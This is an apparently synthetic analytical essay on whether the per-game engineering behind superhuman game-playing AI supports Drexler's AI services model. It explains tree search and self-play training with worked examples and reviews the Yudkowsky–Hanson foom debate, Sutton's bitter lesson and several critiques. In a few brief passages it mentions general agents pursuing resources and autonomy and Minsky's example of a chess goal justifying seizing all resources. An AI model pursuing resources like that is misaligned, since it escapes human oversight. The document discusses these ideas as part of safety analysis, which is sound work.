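# Per-game engineering in superhuman game-playing AI as evidence for the AI services model

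## The services model and the parts of a game-playing system

Computer programs have beaten the strongest human players at a growing list of games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Later systems beat strong human players at the video games StarCraft II (AlphaStar) and Dota 2 (OpenAI Five), at poker (Pluribus) and at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation (Cicero). Each of these systems plays one game, and a team chose its design and fitted it to that game.

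Eric Drexler proposed the AI services model as an alternative to the single general agent that many writers have expected very capable AI to be. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes general AI as an expanding set of systems that each do a limited job, with research and development producing new ones as people need them. Superhuman game-playing systems that were each built for one game seem to fit this description well.

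*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single DeepMind algorithm that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The researchers trained a separate instance for each game, and the instance that plays chess cannot play Go. The algorithm is a general method, meaning a learning or planning algorithm that people can apply to many games with little change. Each instance is a trained player, meaning the fixed system that a method produces for one game. AlphaZero therefore counts as three narrow products or one broad one, depending on whether a writer counts trained players or methods. Much of the dispute over what game systems show depends on this choice and on how much work people had to do between one game and the next.

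### Services, agents and two separations

From here on, "AI service" means an AI system that performs a bounded task for a client, with bounded resources and in bounded time. The client may be a person or another program. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation, where the system receives a text, returns it in another language, and is then finished. The task is bounded, but the system's knowledge need not be. For example, knowing chemistry helps a system translate chemistry books, but its task is still only translation.

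The services model, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), is Drexler's account of general AI as an expanding set of services that includes the service of developing new ones. The set could cover nearly everything without any single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given the year before the report, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He reasons that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and that a computer system can develop a capability by building another system that has it, without changing itself. On this view, the development process as a whole is general, while each product can stay narrow. Drexler offers the model both as a description of how AI development already works, which game-playing systems can test, and as advice on how to continue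 it.

A general agent is one system that pursues goals across many domains and acquires the skills it needs by itself. Drexler argues against a stricter version, the AGI agent, which is a single, opaque, self-modifying system that contains both the machinery of development and the thing developed. A system can plan and act without being a general agent. A self-driving car does both, and Drexler counts it as an agent that provides a service. He also concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and dangerous agents. In classifying a chess program, then, the label "agent" matters less than whether the program's task is bounded and where its new skills come from.

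Much of Drexler's argument depends on two distinctions, the first of which is between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. An expert who took a drug that blocked new memories would still have that expertise. Humans normally have both abilities together, but Drexler points out that software developers routinely separate them, since each released version of a system can be fixed and learn nothing while it runs.

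The other separation is between developing a system and running it. A translation service can run without the machinery used to build it, and its developers can use far more computing power to build it than any single translation requires. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used more than 5,000 specialised chips to train each player and four to run it in a match. Drexler claims only that development and operation can be separated, and he accepts that a single system could combine learning and acting. The many game players whose skills are fixed after training are therefore evidence that the separation is practical and common, but they don't show whether a combined system could do as well or better.

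### How a program chooses a move

As Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, most strong game programs combine search with an evaluation function. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. The evaluation function gives a position a numerical score for how good it is. Alan Turing proposed this combination for chess in the early 1950s, and Deep Blue still used it. The classic form of search, minimax, tries every move and assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. That approach failed in Go, where progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which samples only some lines of play.

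AlphaGo and its successors guide the sampling with neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move. A value network takes a position and outputs the expected result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In a game without draws, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

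Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At first sight A looks best. The program now runs a series of lookaheads, or simulations. Each one starts at the current position and moves down the tree of moves and replies, at every step taking the move with the highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the scoring rule, which in plain notation is:

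score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after playing the move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all available moves. The constant c sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried.

Say that nine simulations have run. Six tried A and found an average value of 0.10, two tried B and found 0.40, and one tried C and found −0.20. With c set to 1, the scores are:

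- A: 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.36
- B: 0.40 + 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.70
- C: −0.20 + 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.05

The tenth simulation therefore goes to B. It continues through the opponent's replies by the same rule until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The value network rates that position at, say, 0.55 for the player choosing the move. The program uses this value to update the averages along the path, which raises B's average to 0.45. If the averages then stay the same, about 85 of the first 100 simulations will have gone to B, 14 to A and one to C. The program plays the move with the most visits, which is B, although the policy network had given A the highest probability.

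The policy network narrows this search by directing few visits to unpromising moves. With the value network, the program can also search less deeply, because it can rate a position without playing the game to its end. The search also needs the rules of the game, or at least a model of them, to work out what position each move leads to, and neither network provides this.

### How a program learns to play

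Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system through reward. In the standard setup, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent receives observations from an environment and uses a policy to choose actions. "Agent" here means whatever chooses the actions, even a program that only plays noughts and crosses. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, and the value function gives that expected sum from any starting state. In a board game the reward typically comes only at the end, so the value of a position is effectively a forecast of the result.

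Self-play is training in which a system learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. In AlphaZero's version the network starts with random parameters and plays both sides, searching before each move. Every position in a finished game then supplies two lessons. One is the search's own distribution of visits, which exists as soon as the search stops. The other is the final result, which, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes, becomes available only when the game is over. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce an error that combines the two:

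error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result and v the value that the network predicted. The sum runs over the moves, with π for the share of visits that the search gave to a move and p for the policy network's probability. (Silver and colleagues add a small penalty on large parameters.)

In the example above, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search returned 0.14, 0.85 and 0.01. The second part of the error is then about 1.12, and it would fall to 0.46 if the policy matched the search exactly. If the network had rated the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first part would be 0.9 squared, or 0.81. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce both parts. The next search starts from better guesses and so produces better training targets, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

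A program can learn through self-play without human games, but it needs a fast and accurate software version of the game in which it can play and lose any number of times.

Imitation learning trains a system to predict what human players did in recorded games. The original AlphaGo was first trained this way, on 30 million positions from games between human experts, and self-play and tree search then improved its play. Imitation lets a system skip the long early phase of random blundering, but it works only for games with many records of human play, which a newly invented game lacks.

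When training ends, developers freeze the player's parameters. The trained player still searches during matches, but the search doesn't change those parameters, so it starts its hundredth match with the same ones as its first. This is a concrete example of Drexler's separation of learning from competence.

### Five kinds of effort

The table sorts the inputs to a game-playing system under five headings, to help assess how much of the system was specific to its game. Effort under any heading can be shared across games or per-game, meaning work, data and computing that somebody must supply anew for each game.

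| Kind of effort | What it covers | Shared across games | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Researchers, engineers, expert players, months of work | A team that maintains one training program for many games | Engineers who spend a year on one game |
| Algorithm and architecture | Learning and search methods, the layout of the network | Tree search that works on any two-player board game | A network component that mirrors one game's units |
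| Interface | The encodings and software through which a system receives the state of a game and sends its moves | One input format for a whole family of games | A numbered list of every kind of chess move |
| Human data and game knowledge | Recorded games, rules, expert advice, hand-written goals | Text or video that covers many games | 30 million positions from expert Go |
| Computing and training infrastructure | Chips, simulators, the software that runs training | A cluster and code base that serve every project | The training run for one game |

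A small project from Taiwan shows how work divides among these headings in practice. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules make that puzzle hard. A player places blocks on an eight-by-eight grid to complete lines. The algorithm, a descendant of AlphaZero that can handle chance, came from earlier research, and the training software came from an existing framework, MiniZero, so both were shared effort. The team had to write a version of the puzzle with adjustable rules and repeat the training, on a single machine with four graphics cards.

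Wang and colleagues trained a new player for every variant of the rules, even when the change was tiny. The player that could choose from three blocks on each turn averaged 6,544 points, close to the cap of 6,750. A player trained the same way but given only one block per turn averaged 39. Wang and colleagues think this variant is too hard, which is plausible. Whatever the reason, the method transferred easily to a new variant but did not guarantee a strong player there.

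### Shared and per-game cost

A simple sum keeps the two sorts of cost apart. Let F be the cost of everything that the games share, and let c1, c2 and so on up to cn be the per-game costs of n games. Then:

total = F + c1 + ... + cn

This sum and the five headings are this report's own way of comparing projects that reported their work very differently. They don't come from Drexler or from the teams that built the systems. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the sum for the famous systems, and it adds together things as different as salaries, chips and recorded games. It is useful for showing what a given piece of evidence can and cannot settle.

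Suppose two laboratories build game-playing systems, and we count only months of skilled work. Laboratory X spends 90 months on a general method and then 10 months on each game. Laboratory Y has no general method and spends 40 months on each game. For one game, X needs 100 months and Y needs 40. Both need 120 months for three games. For ten games, X needs 190 months and Y needs 400. As the number of games grows, X's average work per game falls towards 10 months but stays above it, while Y's remains at 40.

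Suppose an outsider sees only the first game from X and knows that it took 100 months. The outsider cannot tell whether 90 months of that work can be reused for the next game or none of it can. Systems such as AlphaStar and Pluribus raise the same problem, because a project that plays one game shows only the total, F + c1. Until someone tries the same tools on a second game, large teams and long schedules are weak evidence that each game requires a lot of new work.

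The line between F and c can also shift later, because work that looks specific to one game or class of games may turn out to be shared. The original AlphaZero could not handle dice or shuffled pieces. Researchers then extended it to games of chance, and Wang and colleagues were able to reuse that extension.

Drexler makes the related point that the cost of training can be spread over all the copies of a system in use, because copying a learned skill takes only a download. A million copies of a chess player therefore cost little more than one, but copying doesn't reduce the cost of developing the first Go player.

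Finally, the sum shows how large c is, but not who does the per-game engineering. People may do it, by writing an interface or collecting recorded games. A separate AI system may do the same engineering on request, as the services model predicts, since it counts developing new services as a service. Or the player itself may work out unaided how to perceive, practise and win an unfamiliar game. Only in this last case would the player be acquiring its own skills, as the definition of a general agent requires.

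## The case that game systems fit the services model

People chose the games for AlphaGo, AlphaStar and the other well-known systems, and people did the engineering for each one. The systems arranged none of this themselves, so supporters of the services model can use them to make a strong case. Most of the points in that case come from Drexler's report, although he never combines them into an argument about games.

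### Games and reinforcement learning in Drexler's account

Drexler mentions games only in passing, listing "beating Go masters" alongside translating languages, steering cars and recognising faces as tasks that AI applications already perform. A Go-playing system fits the definition of an AI service because it receives a position and returns a move, on fixed hardware and within a time limit, and its job ends with the game. It need not represent the fact that it is playing a game.

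*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a workshop talk, contrasts services with general agents in a table. By default, an agent in the usual models pursues resources and autonomy, while a service completes its task. Stronger optimization makes the agent more powerful and more general, but the service more effective and more focused. The report explains that abilities a task doesn't require use up computing power, so developers who care about cost will leave them out, just as the designers of a race car leave out seats for passengers. Go and chess systems fit the description of a service, since long optimization made them better at their games and at nothing else.

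To fit reinforcement learning into the services model, Drexler separates the developers, the training system and the trained agent. People who discuss AI safety sometimes treat systems trained through reward as agents that seek it, which makes reinforcement learning seem harder to fit. For AlphaZero, the three parts were the team at DeepMind, the self-play software and the finished player. Only training used the reward, and the player needed none to play its matches. The training system also gained nothing when a player won, since running games is just part of the computation that training requires.

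In the services model, reinforcement learning is a tool for building services, which need not be agents. Drexler cites researchers who used it to design the architecture of neural networks for recognising images.

### How well skills transfer between tasks

A critic could reply that these products are narrow only because nobody tried hard enough to train a broad one. End-to-end training, in which a single network learns everything between the raw input and the final result, had already produced striking results in games when Drexler wrote. The next section discusses the objection that it undercuts his model.

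Drexler doubts that the approach would extend to every task. A single system that held conversations, drove cars and did AI research would need inputs, an architecture and a training objective that suited all three. He sees no compelling advantage in building one, because it is difficult to transfer what a system learns on one task to another, "even across a range of similar games". He cites a single paper to support this claim about transfer.

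*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that related reinforcement learning tasks often interfere with each other when a network trains on several at once, even though one would expect them to help. Each task pushes the shared parameters in its own direction, so progress on one can undo progress on another. A task with large rewards can also dominate the training.

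The remedy that Teh and colleagues propose gives every task its own policy and adds a shared policy for what the tasks have in common. Each task policy trains on an adjusted reward. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, it is:

adjusted reward = R − a log(p / p₀) − b log p

R is the reward from the task, p is the probability that the task's own policy gives the chosen action, and p₀ is the probability that the shared policy gives it. The constants a and b set the strength of the two extra terms. If both policies give an action a probability of 0.25, the middle term is zero. If the task policy's probability rises to 0.5, the middle term subtracts 0.69a, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds at least that much elsewhere. The last term favours unlikely actions, which keeps the policy exploring. The shared policy keeps moving towards the centre of the task policies, which transfers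 what is learned on each task to the others.

The team tested the method in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, against three baselines. One trained a separate policy for each task, another trained a single policy on all the tasks, and the third combined a shared network with a separate one for each task.

| Set of tasks | How much the tasks differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes | Little: each has its own fixed layout | Distral learned faster and finished higher than all three baselines |
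| 4 navigation tasks | Moderately: random maps and various goals, such as carrying objects back to the start | Distral finished higher and was more stable |
| 8 laser-tag levels | A lot: different maps and opponents, and some levels require jumping | Separate training was the best baseline, and Distral was not significantly better |

The laser-tag result matters most for the argument about services. The eight levels used the same kind of screen image and the same controls, but players trained separately did about as well as players that shared what they learned. If there is so little transfer within one environment, one would expect little between chess and StarCraft, which share neither images nor moves.

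Still, the paper supports Drexler less firmly than his citation suggests. Its main result is a method that made sharing work on two of the three sets of tasks and clearly beat simple joint training on the third. The networks were also tiny by later standards, so the experiments cannot show how much a much larger one could share.

An earlier result was more favourable to sharing. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained a single new network to reproduce what several others did, but only after a separate network had been trained on each Atari video game. The combined network outperformed both its single-game teachers and a network trained jointly on the games.

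Both papers predate the large language models that prompted Drexler to revisit his own paper in 2023. Given the evidence in the two papers, it was reasonable for developers of the time to build a separate player for each game, but the papers don't show that separate players will always be better.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from the game record runs as follows:

1. For each system, people chose the game in advance, and they built, trained and tested the system for it.
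2. The trained player beat strong humans at that game and could play no other.
3. The trained player neither sought nor acquired any further skill.
4. Therefore, in each of these cases, directed development produced very high competence without a general agent.

The conclusion follows, and it matters because it rules out the idea that a machine must be generally intelligent before it can outplay the best humans at Go or poker. But two of the premises support less than they seem to.

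Premise 3 is true almost by construction. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarking around 1990 that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. AlphaZero did nothing of the kind, but its only outputs were moves in the game, so it could not have acquired a computer or taken up a second game whatever its goals. Its record shows that developers can bound a task by limiting the interface, but it is not evidence about how a system with wider powers of action would behave.

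People supplied the general intelligence in these projects, which complicates premise 1. Every project depended on researchers who fit the definition of a general agent, except that they were human: they set their own subgoals, learned new techniques and could have moved to another field. So the record shows that development can succeed without a general *artificial* agent when people fill that role. Drexler also expects AI services to take over the technical work of development, while people increasingly describe tasks and judge results. The game systems cannot confirm that prediction, because people built them by hand.

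### Where the argument goes beyond Drexler

Drexler never compares how much engineering different games required, so anyone who argues from per-game effort to strengthen the case is extending his model. The argument would be that if every game took a team of specialists and years of work, then skill at one game evidently did not bring skill at the next, and building game players looks like ordinary product development.

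A few of Drexler's passages come close to describing per-game engineering. He describes developers who combine generic components with earlier work and then train the result on data for one task. He also says it would be surprising if a single network architecture were best for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. He adds that the practical value of AI depends partly on how much time, money and human effort it takes to acquire a service.

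Heavy per-game engineering is awkward evidence for the services model because it supports the claim that people directed the work but weakens the claim that services could affordably cover everything. Drexler reports that critics have objected to the potentially high cost of developing so many separate systems. If every new service took 40 months of skilled work, as every game did at Laboratory Y in the earlier example, a comprehensive set of services would be extremely expensive, and a single agent that learned for itself would look more attractive.

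Drexler's model works better if per-game effort is low. He imagines a compact "learning kernel", a general program that could generate systems for learning Go, languages or vision. He also describes development services that would build a missing capability on request, which would require data and computing the first time the capability was used. A general method for games could fill this role, as long as each player it produces has a bounded task.

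### Three claims that the record might support

Supporters of the services model could use the game record to defend any of three claims:

- People direct the development of AI systems.
- The products are narrow.
- General agents would add little value.

The well-known game systems support the claims about direction and narrowness, at least in their own cases. Even this support is partly a selection effect, because a team that sets out to beat a Go champion will end up with a Go player. The record therefore reflects what people attempted as well as what was possible.

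The claim about general agents does not follow from the other two, because it compares the systems people built with one that nobody built. Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Laboratory X, from the earlier example, spends 90 months on a general method and 10 months on each game. Suppose a general agent would take 150 months to build and then need one month of human help per game. For one game, Laboratory X needs 100 months and the agent's builders need 151, so it makes sense to build the narrow player. For ten games the figures are 190 and 160, and the general agent takes less time from seven games onward.

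If every laboratory had wanted systems for only two or three games, people would have directed all the development and every product would have been narrow. But a general agent would still have been worth building for anyone who wanted to cover seven or more games.

Drexler defends the claim about general agents on other grounds. He argues that people value AI for the services it delivers, so an agent that delivered the same services would offer nothing extra. The agent would also have to contain the equivalent of a research and development process, and putting that process inside one system would not make it simpler. Finally, specialised systems can learn in parallel, because many bodies of knowledge, such as organic chemistry and customer relations, have little to do with each other.

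These arguments concern resources and organization, and they depend on whether integration also saves resources. If a single system learned unfamiliar tasks faster because of everything it had learned before, it would have an advantage over a collection of separately trained services. Drexler could answer that services can share components and a common development system, which would capture some of the same savings, but experience with game-playing systems trained one at a time cannot show how much.

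### What this reading predicts about per-game cost

If game-playing systems are services, each new game should still take some work, because a person or another system must define the task, connect the software to the game and produce a player. This should take less effort as shared components accumulate and AI does more of the development. The remaining work should happen outside the trained player, which should be complete when delivered and play only its own game.

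The amount of engineering each game requires is therefore a poor test of the services model by itself. The model can accommodate both the heavy engineering of the hand-built systems of the 2010s and the lighter engineering of the automated development Drexler expects, so neither gives it much support. Who or what does the engineering is more informative.

It would be strong evidence against the services model reading if a single system could reach expert strength at an unfamiliar game without anyone building for that game. It would also be evidence against the reading if one player trained on many games beat the specialist at each of them using the same total resources, since there would be little reason left to build players separately. A general method that produces a new narrow player for each game would still fit the reading, as long as people or separate development systems decide what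 to build.

These tests need to be set in advance, because the services model can fit almost any result. Drexler accepts that general agents could be useful and counts them as one of the services a comprehensive set would include, so no game system could contradict this broad version of the model. Game evidence can test a narrower version, which holds that skill comes from a development process outside the player, and that players built this way are cheaper or better than an agent that learns each game for itself.

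## The case that general methods undercut the services model

Critics of the services model argue that if one method can master many games with little change, the per-game engineering in earlier systems was a passing stage. A growing collection of specialised products would then be a poor guide to where AI is heading.

This argument is older than Drexler's report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued over Go in October 2017, fifteen months before it appeared. They were debating rapid takeoff, or "foom", in which one small AI system improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. Neither was discussing services, but whether foom is possible depends partly on how much special-purpose knowledge and machinery a system needs for each new field, and per-game effort is one measure of that.

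### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky says Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of particular fields, and through components that many specialised companies would build and sell to each other. Yudkowsky himself put more weight on architecture, the basic design of the learning system. DeepMind later announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play alone and became stronger than all earlier versions of AlphaGo.

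In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. It used none of the Go knowledge that players had built up over centuries, yet it played better than its predecessor and had a simpler design. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that the need for such knowledge would keep AI from advancing quickly in many fields at once. A single laboratory had also built the system without a market of component suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, even though no system was improving itself.

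Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but argued that if progress will be slow and depend on many suppliers even for systems as general as humans, it should not look so fast and simple for systems that lack this generality. He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise without limit, and answered that people had the same closed world and still needed centuries to learn the game. He said that anyone who thinks other fields contain facts that a fast learner cannot pick up quickly should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

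Hanson replied that computer science already has many simple, general tools that outperform people, including algorithms for sorting lists and linear regression for making predictions. AlphaGo Zero added another, and he expected more to follow, but he doubted that a few such tools would ever be enough. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools, and the combinations are so complicated that managing them is the main difficulty. In such systems, which Hanson thinks include the human brain, the details matter more than the architecture. He had told Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, that the more distinct modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them.

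The two disagree about how much of a system general methods can replace. Suppose a product has 100 components that each take a month to build. If an existing general method can replace two of them, the product still takes 98 months, but if it can replace 95, the product takes five. Learning and search could handle nearly everything Go required, so the result was dramatic. Hanson claims that a system as broad as an economy would be different, and success in Go cannot settle whether he is right.

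Hanson (2016) observed in *How Different AGI Software?* that a Go program has about the scope of an ordinary software product, and that small teams sometimes make large gains in such products. A human-level AI would need a range of abilities closer to that of a whole nation, where any single innovation makes much less difference.

Yudkowsky complained that this position might be impossible to test, because Hanson could call every system too narrow until it was too late. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson described observations that would change his mind. He argued that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how common large advances are, just as one large earthquake is little evidence of how often they occur, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence. If machine learning advances in unusually big steps, its citations should also be concentrated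 on unusually few papers, and Hanson expected that they were not. The citation test is fair but indirect, because it measures how much attention papers receive, while the dispute is about how much work it takes to apply a method somewhere new. AlphaZero, which extended the approach to chess and shogi, was closer to a direct test. Its success supported Yudkowsky, but only modestly, because Go, chess and shogi are all two-player board games with no hidden information.

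Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, distinguished his own claim, about whether innovation comes in a few big steps or many small ones, from Drexler's, about whether one system will do a wide range of jobs. AlphaGo Zero was a big step in innovation, yet it did a single narrow job. A defender of the services model can therefore grant Yudkowsky nearly everything he said about Go and reply that a general method is a development tool whose products may still be narrow.

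### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published the best-known case for general methods two months after Drexler's report. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods eventually work best because computing keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning can use as much computing as is available, while knowledge that researchers build in by hand cannot scale this way and often complicates a system so that extra computing helps less.

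According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a field into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scaled up search or learning instead. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov while most computer-chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with self-play as well as search. Sutton also finds the pattern in speech recognition and computer vision, and he advises researchers to build in only methods that can discover knowledge, not the knowledge people have already discovered.

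If he is right, much of the specialised work in a services economy will be useful only for a short time. Laboratory Y spent 40 months of skilled work on each game in the earlier example, and a general method would overtake its players one after another.

Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, objects that Sutton's chess example is more mixed than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. For example, when a rook stood behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would get on an open file. Its developers considered this rule critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls the program a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. He guesses, while admitting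 he has no evidence, that a program built on AlphaZero's approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton says general methods are "ultimately" the most effective without saying whether that means five years or a hundred. A simple model shows what one would need to know. Let R be the cost of the computing that a general method needs today, divided by the cost of building an equally good system with experts. If the price of computing halves every h years and the experts' cost stays the same, the general method becomes cheaper after:

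years = h × log₂ R

With R at 64 and h at two years, the answer is 12 years. A developer with a customer waiting would be right to hire the experts, and someone looking back after 30 years would be right to agree with Sutton. The bitter lesson can therefore be true while hand-fitted services remain the sensible thing to build for a decade at a time.

The value of R also varies between fields. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. In protein folding and parts of physics, combining machine learning with known symmetries has worked very well. If he is right, Go suits Sutton's argument unusually well, because even the best players struggle to state exactly what makes a position good, although the rules take only a few lines to write down.

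Sutton has since limited the lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. Patel also raised Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a DeepMind method that extended AlphaZero's approach to Atari games, was a general framework for training specialised players, each of which learned one game. Sutton answered that its developers had never set out to make one agent for all the games, and that nothing in the idea prevents it. He thinks of an agent as living in a single world, as a person does, where chess and Atari are different situations.

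That is a good defence of what the method could do, but Sutton added that AI has no reliable automatic way to make learning in one situation help in another. He said that when systems generalize well, it is because researchers tried different representations until they found one that worked. If so, people were still doing by hand the part that would turn a general method into a general agent. Patel objected that language models had progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to solving many kinds of Olympiad problem. Sutton replied that nobody knows enough about what those models saw in training to say why they succeed. His caution is reasonable for any one test, but less convincing when models succeed across so many tasks.

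### Learned connections between parts

Some people challenge the services model more directly because they doubt that separate components will stay competitive. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's report includes the objection that end-to-end training usually beats a design that people have split into parts. Shah thought this had already happened in computer vision and language, and was happening in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured designs need less computing power, but he expected integrated systems to overtake them later at most tasks.

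Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, explained why that might happen. He argued that people don't understand thinking well enough to decide what each part of a system should do and what it should pass to the others. A system that learns its own internal divisions should therefore beat one whose divisions people specified, or even one whose divisions they could understand. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and hand the result to another that did the writing.

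Ngo added an argument about efficiency. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services turn out to need the same faculties, one system that has them would be more efficient than many that each learn them separately. And if that system could pick up new tasks as fast as people can, nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo thinks it would then no longer be a service in any useful sense.

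Go partly supports his argument about learned divisions. AlphaGo Zero replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with a single network, so training determined what choosing moves and judging positions have in common. But people designed the search, which stayed outside the network, and decided that the network would give it move probabilities and a value. This general method therefore kept a division of labour between network and search that its designers chose and understood.

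Drexler told Shah by email that integrated agents seem simpler or more efficient because an opaque box hides their mechanism. This is a sound warning about simplicity, but it does not answer the claim about performance, since a system with a complicated mechanism can still perform better. The exchange led Shah to split his objection in two. He still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones at any given task, but he thought it reasonable to predict that they would be specialised for bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans. Much of the services model is compatible with this view, because a bounded service does not have to be modular inside.

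Hanson answered both critics with an analogy to firms. A company tends to make whatever needs close coordination with its main decisions and buy the rest, which is one reason economies don't collapse into a single giant firm. He expects AI systems to divide in the same way, and he notes that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure. The analogy is right to focus on how much close coordination the work needs, but it doesn't establish how much that is. Ngo uses his essay example to argue that much intellectual work needs close coordination.

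### If one learning algorithm were enough

In the comments under his summary, Shah wrote that a general agent might arrive before comprehensive services if, for example, somebody found "the one true learning algorithm", a single procedure that could learn anything. Another commenter, John Maxwell, replied that being general and pursuing goals are separate properties. Developers could replace every service's algorithm with the universal one without making the services any more like agents. A translation service would still only translate, much as AlphaZero's single algorithm produced three players that could each play only one game.

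Shah mostly agreed, but he thought the order of events would matter. A general agent would have little to add if services already did most valuable work when a universal algorithm appeared. If the algorithm came first, Shah predicted that somebody would build a general agent to capture the gains that services had not yet delivered. A general method can therefore produce narrow products while making broader systems easier to build. The game record is little help in judging whether anyone would build those broader systems, since it reflects what people set out to build.

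Large language models made the question less hypothetical. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the shared model. In the earlier sum, this moves almost all the cost from c to F.

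Barnett concluded that automation could spread suddenly, whereas the original services model had suggested to him that it would advance slowly from task to task. He thought only a few companies could afford the general model. He still expected specialised products, because a large general model costs more to run than a smaller one trimmed for a single job.

Drexler (2023), in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, accepted part of the criticism. He had imagined specialised services running on specialised systems, but a single technology was now translating, writing code and answering medical questions. His earlier report had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he maintained that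 general capabilities also make it easier to produce systems with focused roles, and said he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable.

### Whether the services reply fits every result

Defenders of the services model can answer AlphaGo Zero, the bitter lesson and a hypothetical universal algorithm in the same way, by saying that a general method is only a development tool. A reply that works against so many objections may have little content. The table lists what defenders could say about four possible results in games, and what they would have to give up with each answer.

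| Result | The defender's answer | The claim that the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every game needs its own design and data | People develop each product separately | A comprehensive set of services would be cheap |
| One method produces a separate player for each game | The method is a development tool | Each field needs its own specialised methods |
| One network plays many games at expert level, on request | One technology supplies many bounded services | Separate skills need separate systems |
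| One system chooses unfamiliar games and masters them unaided | The system is an agent, and agents can provide services | Skill comes from a development process outside the player |

A defender of the services model can always answer, but only by making concessions. By the last row, the defender still uses the word "service" but has given up nearly everything that made the model informative. The reply is strongest in the second row, which describes AlphaZero.

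Ngo warned that the term "service" might be too fuzzy for more powerful systems. If any useful computation counts, he wrote, then each lobe of the human brain is a service too. The same difficulty arose in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, where one commenter argued that GPT-4 was closer to a single agent than Drexler's readers would have expected, because its copies are identical, have the same memories and contain no separate modules. Barnett agreed that these facts counted against Drexler, but he observed that the copies did not coordinate to achieve long-term goals, and he called GPT-4 a bounded service. They agreed on most of the facts but not on which ones mattered. Barnett was right about the GPT-4 of 2023 on Drexler's definition of a service, though the commenter was also right that a forecast of many separately built specialists had not done well.

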